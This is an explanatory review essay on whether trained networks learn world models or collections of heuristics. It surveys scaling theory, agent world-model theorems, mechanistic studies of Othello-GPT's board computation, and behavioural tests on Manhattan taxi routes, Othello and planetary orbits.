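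Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text. A network with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them when they made up a quarter of the training text or less, and improved steadily only when the share rose above 30%. Even at 30%, each person's biography accounted for only about one token in a million. More training barely helped at lower shares: at 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the network had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers found similar thresholds when the task was to calculate the slope of a line through two points, which means small networks failed to learn even a one-line rule when examples were too rare.

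The threshold falls as networks grow. In theory, the lowest frequency at which a network learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the network's capacity and α describes how quickly its loss on web text falls with size. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283 and measured 1.152. At the measured rate, a network ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. The capacity argument therefore predicts that larger language models will learn more of the rare subjects, so it doesn't imply that chess will always be too rare to learn.

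Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar reasoning to everything a language model learns. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, and that networks learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th quantum helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then the loss of a network that has learned n quanta exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls smoothly as networks grow, as researchers observe. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for the Pythia language models. At that rate, learning ten times as many quanta would remove only about 17% of the loss above the minimum, so predicting text must reward learning a very large number of things that are each rarely useful.

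A quantum can be an exact procedure, so a long list of quanta isn't necessarily a bag of heuristics. Michaud and colleagues give the example of completing "2534 + 7261 = ", where memorising answers becomes very inefficient as the numbers get larger. Their theory concerns how often a network uses each piece of knowledge, and would fit a network with a complete board tracker as well as one with thousands of phrase patterns.

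The theory's assumptions are also open to doubt. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they accept that some quanta may depend on others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from first principles, but suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

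### One model for many contexts

The same inequality also supports a strong argument for a shared model. The frequency f includes every context in which a sub-model helps, but the parameters it takes up, c, are counted only once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are fifty kinds of text, from recipes to crime novels, and that in each kind the network needs to know where something is to predict 1 in 5,000 of all tokens. If knowing this saves 0.2 bits each time, fifty separate rules of thumb would save 0.002 bits per token in total. One general method of tracking locations would save just as much, and would be the better choice if it took up fewer parameters than the fifty rules combined. Variety in the training text can therefore favour either heuristics or a shared model, depending on how much the contexts have in common.

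Memorised facts can be part of this shared structure. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network can combine rare items it has memorised to handle cases it has not seen.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes much further. In a 2023 interview that Shai and colleagues quote, he said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes him calling text "a projection of the world" from which a network learns a compressed, usable representation of people and their circumstances. If all texts reflect one world, a model of that world would be useful in more contexts than anything else. But the claim depends on what counts as predicting "well". Even in Othello, correcting the last few errors reduces the loss very little,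 and a network with limited capacity may do better to use its parameters elsewhere.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, they match more closely in which inputs they represent as similar. The researchers hypothesise that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The match is indirect evidence for shared structure, because it would be surprising if every network had its own arbitrary collection of heuristics.

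Researchers disagree about how similar different networks' representations are. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for ways in which a network's size can inflate similarity scores. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in overall similarity then largely disappeared, but larger networks were still more alike in which items they represented as nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, then showed that the correction itself can make the overall trend disappear, so whether overall similarity increases with network size remains an open question.

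The meaning of this agreement is also unclear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the hypothesis compelling but reports no consensus on what networks are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on one measure), which suggests that part of the resemblance comes from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such similarity measures cannot establish what a representation is about. Two networks trained on similar text might agree because they learned the same heuristics.

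### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of the reply for agents that pursue goals. They use "world model" in a more demanding sense than a representation of the current state. For them, it is an approximation of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, which is what an agent would need to simulate its actions. The theorem has three conditions:

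- **The environment.** It has finitely many states, the agent can see the current one completely, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- **The agent.** It accepts goals as instructions and always takes the same action given the same goal and history.
- **Its competence.** On every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

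Anyone who can query such an agent can then recover an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The researcher sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. Over many presses, the door can open at most k times or more than k times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so the researcher can raise k until the agent's choice switches, then use that value of k to estimate the probability that a press opens the door.

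If the true probability is 0.5 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one with δ = 0.5. For rare events, the guarantee is much weaker relative to the probability. When the probability is 0.001, even a perfect agent's error bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents need not learn every rare transition.

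The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A network learning to predict text isn't pursuing goals at all, since its predictions do not change the text that comes next. The theorem is more relevant to language models that are later trained for long tasks. Even for these models, it shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information. It does not show that the agent uses the information to plan, or that training will produce a sufficiently competent agent. Richens and colleagues note that the openness of the real world limits how accurately anything can model it, and that success on long tasks is not guaranteed when an accurate model is unattainable.

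*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided that δ is below one-half. The extended theorem covers even an agent to which every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. The agent needs the right probabilities to choose between two bets, even if it never finds out whether it won. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. Text prediction resembles this case because the training loss depends only on the words, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a text predictor represents the events behind them.

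## How does an Othello model compute the board and the legal moves?

Nobody can yet list the rules that a large language model uses to predict text, but researchers can get much closer for Othello-GPT. In the 2024 report that reminded Mitchell of epicycles, student researchers examined how the network's internals turn a list of moves into a board, and a board into a set of legal moves. Their best guess was that the network had learned a bag of heuristics, even though the game has a short exact rule.

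The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. In each layer, eight attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and then 2,048 neurons work on each move's activations, which are a list of 512 numbers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of these numbers and, if the sum is high enough, fires and adds a fixed pattern to the list. The heads and neurons all add to the same list, so researchers can measure how far each one moves it in a direction found by a linear probe, such as the direction for "C4 is mine".

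### Which squares are occupied

Empty squares are easy to find because a square stays occupied once its token appears in the record. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note behind the 2024 report, reports that each of the 60 playable squares seems to have exactly one neuron in layer 0 that fires when a player has just filled it. When B3 appears, for example, neuron 1442 pushes the activations away from "B3 is blank" more than 100 times as strongly as the average neuron in its layer.

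At later moves, attention heads supply the same fact. One head in layer 0 attends to the previous move and carries forward which square was filled, and another does the same for the move before that. Other layer 0 heads attend to all the earlier moves of one player or the other. These heads could supply the fact for the rest of the game's earlier moves, but the group did not check this.

None of this is heuristic, because the rule has no exceptions and the network seems to handle all 60 squares in the same way.

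### Whose disc is on each square

Disc colours are harder to compute because the network has to determine which discs each move flipped. The placed disc and the flipped discs all belong to the opponent of whoever moves next, so the network has to mark them as "yours".

The rule that researchers understand best belongs to neuron 421 in layer 1. In the group's notation letters stand for rows, so A4 is on the edge of the board and B4, C4 and D4 run inwards from it. The rule is:

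*If a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

This is a reasonable guess because a disc played on A4 must trap at least one opposing disc, and the discs directly below it are likely candidates. D4 needs no check because it is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. But the rule does not check the colours of B4 and C4. The move may have trapped discs only along the edge or a diagonal, leaving the column below A4 unchanged.

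*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces some of the connections that control neuron 421. The layer-0 neuron that detects a move on A4 excites it, while another layer-0 neuron, number 377, inhibits it if B4 is still empty. Three attention heads check whether B4 appears earlier in the record. If it does, they suppress neuron 377, which allows neuron 421 to fire. The paper does not trace the corresponding check on C4.

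In 50 test games, neuron 421 fired when a player took A4, except in six games where B4 or C4 was still empty. In seven other games it fired, but its output was wrong for at least one square. In one of these, a player took A4 on the 36th move while C4 still belonged to the opponent. The opponent was about to move, so C4 was "mine", but neuron 421 pushed it towards "yours". The probe gave "yours" a probability of more than 80% after layer 1, gave neither label more than 80% after layer 2, and gave "mine", the correct label, more than 80% after layer 3. In another game, the probe read B4 wrongly after layer 0, before neuron 421 had acted, so other parts of the network make similar mistakes.

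The rule is only a small part of the calculation. In the position where the group discovered it, neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the shift towards "yours" on C4. The move on A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains 20–25% of the shift. Two other neurons that respond to the same column contributed another 30%. The rule also applies only to this one line, and the network needs other neurons for the same arrangement one column over.

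Corrections of this kind are common. The group followed the probe's estimates through the network and found that they often rose and fell between layers 0 and 4, then mostly settled around layer 5. We would expect this pattern if the network adds up many rules that are usually right. However, the group applied one of Nanda's probes, trained on layer 6, to every layer, so some of the movement may come from a poor fit in the early layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a separate probe for each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steadily, from 90.8% after layer 0 to 97.1% after layer 2 and 99.5% from layer 5 onwards. Average accuracy can rise steadily even if the estimates for individual squares go back and forth.

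### Copying colours from earlier moves

Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, so a natural method is to start from the previous board and change a few squares. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposed that the attention heads provide the previous board as the starting point.

Hazineh and colleagues found that many heads, including almost every head in layers 2 and 3, attend only to one player's moves. This helps because the labels "mine" and "yours" swap after every move. A head can copy the labels unchanged when it attends an even number of moves back, but has to swap them when the number is odd.

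According to Maar, the heads take a weighted average of the colours a square had at earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. The result is roughly the colour the square took when it last flipped. In one of his examples, the activations for move 19 marked D3 as "yours" after layer 0. Attention in layer 1 changed this to "mine", probably because D3 had flipped three moves earlier. A neuron in the same layer then detected that the latest move had flipped D3 again and set it back to "yours", which was correct. A short program would update the board in much the same way, by taking the old colours and applying the new flips, but the network has to use old boards that it has not finished computing.

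Maar tested the idea on 64,000 games. He reduced the activations to a few directions, mainly those for "mine", "yours" and "has just flipped", and checked whether the attention heads would still write the same colours. They did for 81.8% of occupied squares, and for up to 97% at particular layers, moves and squares. He calls his account a rough approximation of something more complicated. He also found that the board at each layer is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. This would fit a method that needs more layers to follow a longer history.

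Copying does not determine which discs the latest move flips. Maar expected to find single neurons that do, each responding to a particular line of "mine" discs that ends in a "yours" disc. He matched neurons to rules of this form and, for each move, held every neuron at its average activation except those whose rules applied. This reproduced the network's flips no better than disabling every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were still active.

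Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He tested only one family of rules, which excludes the A4 rule because that rule ignores colours. He also checked his code thoroughly on only one example and warns that it may contain a bug. Finally, the test required a few neurons to be sufficient on their own, so it could miss a real rule that works only in combination with others. The A4 rule, for example, explains at most a quarter of the shift in the one case that the group measured.

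### From the board to the legal moves

The 2024 group defines a board pattern as an arrangement that makes a move legal, with an empty square followed in a straight line by one or more opposing discs and then one of the mover's own. If d squares lie beyond the empty square in a given direction, the row of opposing discs can be 1 to d − 1 long, so that direction gives d − 1 patterns. A corner has three directions with seven squares each, which makes 3 × 6 = 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036 patterns, including 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can play.

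The group looked for neurons that detect these patterns. They treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector, counting any activation above a threshold as a yes, and scored it with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the fraction of the neuron's firings that are correct. Recall, R, is the fraction of the relevant boards on which the neuron fires. A perfect detector scores 1. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Most of these neurons fire if any one of several patterns is present, but all the patterns for a given neuron make the same move legal.

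Neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 cover 75.2% of the patterns at this standard, and 90.6% if the required score drops to 0.9. If these are percentages of all 1,036 patterns, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can make a move legal.

To test whether the network uses these neurons, the group disabled them in games where their patterns occurred. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. The effect is specific to the move's square but small, which suggests that other parts of the network also promote the move.

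Disabling a pattern neuron in layer 7 had the opposite effect, raising the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The group suspects that they do this because every legal move is equally likely in the random training games. Without this suppression, a move that is legal along three lines at once might receive three separate boosts and end up with too much probability.

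The network starts computing legal moves before it has finished computing the board. When researchers applied its final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers, the scores of legal moves rose gradually from layer to layer while those of illegal moves fell. Among the illegal moves, empty squares next to a disc scored higher than the rest. The network may have learned that a legal move must be next to a disc, though this alone does not make a move legal.

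Other neurons, such as neuron 18 in layer 0, respond to the move number, whatever moves the players have made. The move number is a useful clue because corner moves are never legal in the first few moves and become more likely later. The group did not establish how the network uses these neurons.

The network no longer seems to use the board in its last two layers. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board representation there had no effect on the predicted moves, although probes could still read it almost perfectly. Maar found that the neurons in layer 7 depend very little on earlier layers except through the last attention heads. When he limited their input to the output of those heads and of layer 0, the share of top-ranked moves that were illegal rose from 0.007% to 0.061%. The middle layers therefore seem to contribute mostly through those heads, and less through the pattern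 neurons' direct effect on the scores.

### How much simple rules explain

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons that follow rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron will fire from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as "Is E2 mine?" The questions can draw on 320 facts, covering the contents of each square, the last move and the discs it flipped.

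In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They also did better than linear formulas, which cannot easily express a combination of conditions. Neurons that follow such rules were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network works out which moves are legal. Singh and colleagues think the earlier layers spread the board calculation over many neurons, which would help explain why Maar's search for single flipping neurons failed.

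They then replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' outputs, several layers at a time, leaving out layer 7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activations, its performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6, so the trees capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A finer test shows how much remains unexplained. For each playable square, the researchers chose two patterns that make it legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They disabled every neuron whose tree responded to one pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the other one did. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area, the results were:

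| Effect on the move's probability | Legal by the disabled pattern | Legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

Disabling the neurons did far more damage in the positions where their trees imply it should, so the neurons do what the trees describe. But in about two-thirds of those positions, the network still gave the move more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other, undiscovered ways of predicting these moves. Some may be rules too long for a four-question tree. A line of three opposing discs involves five conditions: the empty square, the three discs and the mover's own disc at the far end. Others may involve groups of neurons or attention heads, which a separate tree for each neuron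 cannot describe.

### Is it a bag of heuristics?

The label "bag of heuristics" is most accurate for the way the network computes colours. It also suits the A4 rule, which is sometimes wrong, and the neurons that respond to the move number. It does not suit the detection of occupied squares, which is exact, and it fits the pattern neurons poorly. Each pattern guarantees that a move is legal, so a full set of detectors amounts to the rule of the game written out case by case.

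The 2024 group also called the rules independent, which is too strong. Neuron 421 relies on other neurons for information about which squares are occupied, later layers correct its mistakes, and attention carries colours forward from earlier moves. The group could not rule out that the network has also learned a succinct algorithm, and commenters on the report gave several reasons to doubt that a collection of local rules is evidence against one.

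One commenter argued that any algorithm looks like a collection of local checks when a machine runs it in parallel, and gave addition as an example. People add binary numbers from right to left and carry as they go. A circuit that must finish in a few steps has no time to compute the carries one by one, so it checks all the possible sources of a carry at once. A carry reaches a column if both digits are 1 in some column to its right and every column in between contains at least one 1. Checking this for every pair of columns takes a long list of separate checks, which together perform addition exactly. The pattern neurons are very similar, since a move is legal if one of the mover's discs lies somewhere along a line and every square in between holds an opposing disc.

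The comparison is weaker for colours, because neuron 421 sometimes pushes a square the wrong way. The commenter noted that parallel circuits for harder problems also contain false branches that the rest of the circuit must suppress, so a temporary error does not rule out an exact method. Errors in the final output are stronger evidence, and they show that the network is not exact at the end of a game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves over 1,000 games. It was low for most of the game but rose with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

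Othello-GPT's errors and local rules may come at least partly from having only eight layers to follow up to 60 moves. A transformer cannot update a finished board after every move, because each layer can read only what the previous layer produced for earlier moves. If the board for move 20 is complete after layer 5, the calculation for move 21 cannot read it until layer 6, but the board for move 21 should also be complete after layer 5. The commenter who pointed this out concluded that the network has to work with partly computed past boards, and could not think of a clearly more algorithmic design for a transformer of this size. Maar's copying mechanism works within this limit. An exact solution may still exist in theory, but training would not necessarily find it.

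Another possibility is that a short description generates all the rules. In circuit theory, each input size needs its own circuit, and theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate them all. The commenter who raised the example of addition suggested judging Othello-GPT's rules in the same way. The patterns that make moves legal pass this test, since a few lines of code can list them by square, direction and length. It is unknown whether the colour rules pass. If every edge square had a neuron like the one for A4, a single template would describe all of those neurons. Maar's survey of flipping rules found few or no matching neurons for most rules and a great many for some, but his matching method was crude.

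Even a perfect template would only give the researcher a shorter description of the network. The network would still have had to learn a separate copy of the rule for each part of the board, and it would have no copies for the extra squares of a ten-by-ten board. The argument about parallel computation does not remove this practical difference between a general procedure and a complete list of its results.

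The group also suggested that Othello-GPT can memorise many special cases because it is larger than its task requires. A network of the same size can learn chess, whose game tree is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times larger. A smaller network might have to find a more compact method. One commenter proposed training a deep, narrow network on a small but varied set of games, and another wanted to see whether a larger network would combine its rules into something more unified.

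Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time, compared with over 99% for the larger networks. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits of its board much as the full-sized network did. But Hazineh and colleagues did not trace individual rules, so their results do not show whether smaller networks compute the board more compactly.

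### What is represented and how it is computed

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model does not restrict how a network computes its representation. Two networks could represent the same board and use it in the same way, even if one computed it with a compact procedure and the other with thousands of special cases.

In Othello-GPT, the many rules seem to contribute to a single representation of the board. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations after layer 5, and it classified the squares with 99.4% accuracy. After they erased the directions the probe used, a newly trained probe was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three labels. The network therefore has no second copy of the board that a linear probe can read. A bag of heuristics that computed the legal moves directly from the move list would not need a shared board.

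The board is also more orderly than the rules that produce it. An ordinary linear probe uses 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from shared parts. Their probe has a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label. It turns the activations into a matrix B, then scores the claim that square s has label c as

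score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy using little more than half as many parameters as the separate probes. When those probes were compressed to about the same size with a standard method, they reached only 85%. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, since about 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belonged to adjacent squares. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself combines squares and labels this way, and they did not study how it computes the board.

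Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) show in *MetaOthello* that a network can use one kind of internal board for more than one set of rules. They trained a network of the same design on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line, so the same moves can produce different boards in the two games. The probe directions for the two games were still nearly identical, and directions found in one game could be used to edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. They also found a small mechanism in the middle layers that tracks which game is in progress. By changing it, they could control which rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both games.

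How a network learns the board affects how accurately it represents each square. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, compared squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that do not. Probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues traced this to the training signal, because the error on the next move gave the network no measurable push to represent irrelevant squares. The network learned them anyway, partly because it uses the same weights at every move, and a square that is irrelevant now may matter at another point. Errors on later moves also had an effect, because the attention heads at those moves can read the activations of earlier ones. If Maar is right that these heads copy colours forward, the network needs to record a disc's colour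 well before that disc affects which moves are legal.

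## Do models trained on closed rule systems behave as if they knew the rules?

Probes and interventions examine a network's internals, but researchers can also study its behavior alone. A network that has learned the rules of a game should accept the same continuations after any two move lists that lead to the same position, and it should keep making legal moves when a game develops unusually. Closed rule systems suit these tests because their rules determine the correct answer in every case.

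### Two histories that lead to the same state

A network can predict the next move almost perfectly and still confuse states whose legal moves differ only several moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that use longer continuations.

The compression test compares two different histories that lead to the same state. The network generates 30 continuations of the first history, using only tokens above the usual 1% threshold. The researchers then check whether every token in these continuations is also above the threshold after the second history. The pair fails if any token is not, and the score is roughly the share of pairs that pass.

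The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the fraction of those continuations that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the fraction of all continuations the network treats this way that are in fact legal only after the first history. A network that accepted every continuation would pass every compression test but have zero recall.

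### Driving directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions. Each list gives a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and a token that marks the end. The state is the taxi's destination and its current intersection, which is one of 4,580. They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes, a second on 31 million routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random routes.

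On the usual measures, all three did very well. Their top-ranked turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe read the current intersection correctly in at least 91% of cases. When they planned journeys between pairs of places that were not in the training data, 96–99% of their routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The new tests gave a different picture:

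| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even the network trained on random routes failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers compared only the next turn, so the disagreements appeared further along the route.

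Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program followed 6,400 generated routes, using real streets wherever it could. When a route included a turn that no real street allowed, the program added a street, choosing the one that fit the most later turns. The map for the random-route network contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

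Occasional errors would not produce such a map. When the researchers randomly corrupted the same share of correct routes, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real Manhattan. But the program is built on the assumption that the network has a single map, which may be false if the network uses different rules of thumb on different routes.

Detours made the networks produce fewer valid routes. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue from there. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and with detours at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-route network still produced 97% valid routes when half of its turns were detours, and 74% when three-quarters were. When each detour was instead the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the share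 at three-quarters fell to 51%.

Some of this weakness came from stopping the training too early. Vafa and colleagues trained on the random routes for one pass, while Teoh and colleagues trained for six. With ordinary next-token training, Teoh and colleagues reached a compression score of 0.65 and 85% valid routes when three-quarters of turns were random detours. Adding the task of predicting the network's next activations raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%, and cut the effective number of dimensions in the final activations from 160 to 53. The map they reconstructed still had a few false streets, mostly local.

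### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Both completed legal games when they chose every move. When random legal moves replaced 1% of its choices, the championship network finished only 66% of games without an illegal move, and when they replaced 10%, it finished only 5% of games. The random-game network finished at least 96% of games at every replacement rate, even when the researchers substituted the legal moves it ranked lowest.

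For the random-game network, the behavioural results agree with the probe results. The compression test may slightly overstate the network's performance, because the researchers used boards that at least two out of 1,000 simulated games had reached. Late positions hardly ever repeat, so most of these boards probably came from openings, but Othello-GPT makes most of its errors near the end of a game.

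The championship network's score of zero also needs careful interpretation. The order of moves can reveal players' skill and habits, so a good predictor of human games may assign different probabilities to the next move after two histories that reach the same board. With a 1% cut-off, such differences can count as failures. The detour test avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves, and the network failed that test as well.

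Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues but scored only 0.21 for compression. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Learning a new task from the board

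Someone who understands a system can use that understanding on new problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when its data leave several possible. The test works as follows:

1. Choose the states that the network ought to know, such as Othello boards.
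2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all histories leading to the same state share a label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network (train it a little further) on 100 labelled histories.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
5. Repeat with 100 random labellings, starting from the original network each time.

There is no correct label for a state that the copy has not seen, so the test measures consistency. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for history x after fine-tuning on labelling D, and let φ(x) be the state that x leads to. The score for respecting state is

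R = Pr( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

and the score for distinguishing state is

D = 1 − Pr( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Both are averages over many labellings and pairs of histories. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

They tested five architectures on Othello, each trained on 20 million games, and compared them with untrained networks that went through the same fine-tuning. After training, the top-ranked move was legal 99.2% of the time for the simplest recurrent network and 99.9% for the transformer. (The paper's text gives about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another; these figures are from its results table.)

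| Architecture | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, trained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

After training on Othello, the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike and clearly worse at telling different boards apart. The other four architectures, which carry a fixed-size summary from one move to the next, became more consistent about identical boards but also less able to tell different boards apart.

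### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues looked for a pattern in the boards that the networks confused. They proposed next-token coarsening, which means treating two different states as one because they allow the same next moves. In Othello, for example, changing the colour of a disc gives a different board with the same legal moves if the disc lies on no line that matters for the current move.

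The researchers first fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards frequently matched those on the true boards. The researchers then calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first group and 0.625 on the second. All five architectures scored higher on pairs with different legal moves.

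This fits the earlier finding that Othello networks represent irrelevant squares less accurately. But boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, and the published scores cover only trained networks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from learning to predict moves.

A transformer can also coarsen the board state and still play perfectly. If it merges two boards in its final activations, it can still distinguish them later from the move list.

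### Is fine-tuning on random labels a fair test?

Because the labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc are no more likely to share a label than two boards with nothing in common. Othello-GPT represents each square separately, so after fine-tuning we would expect it to make similar predictions for similar boards. That is a sensible way to generalise, but it lowers the distinguishing score. The general version of the test lets researchers restrict the labels to functions that vary smoothly with the state, but the Othello version allows any labelling.

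A low score for respecting state is harder to reconcile with a network that uses the board, because such a network should give the same board the same label. But the untrained transformer scored 0.708 without having learned how discs flip, possibly because histories that contain the same moves often lead to the same board.

Vafa and colleagues tried to prevent this shortcut by picking one common board and taking every legal ordering of the moves that lead to it. This gave them 210 openings of ten moves each, so the test covers only a small part of the game. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 10, the trained transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

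The results were different when the researchers trained networks on more natural tasks: judging which player had more discs, which half of the board held more black discs, and whether Black had more discs along the edges. A transformer that had already learned Othello was more accurate than one that started from scratch, by 95.6% to 75.4% on the first task, 96.5% to 85.5% on the second, and 99.6% to 96.7% on the third. Across architectures, a ratio based on the two consistency scores correlated with performance on these tasks, though the strength varied from 0.46 to 0.97.

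The random-label test is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a network relies on the board by default when it learns something arbitrary from few examples. But training on Othello clearly gave the transformer information about the discs that it could use in new tasks, so the test is a poor measure of whether the network represents the board.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar experiment on planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of this state, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

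They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which should follow

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers gave a simple model the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

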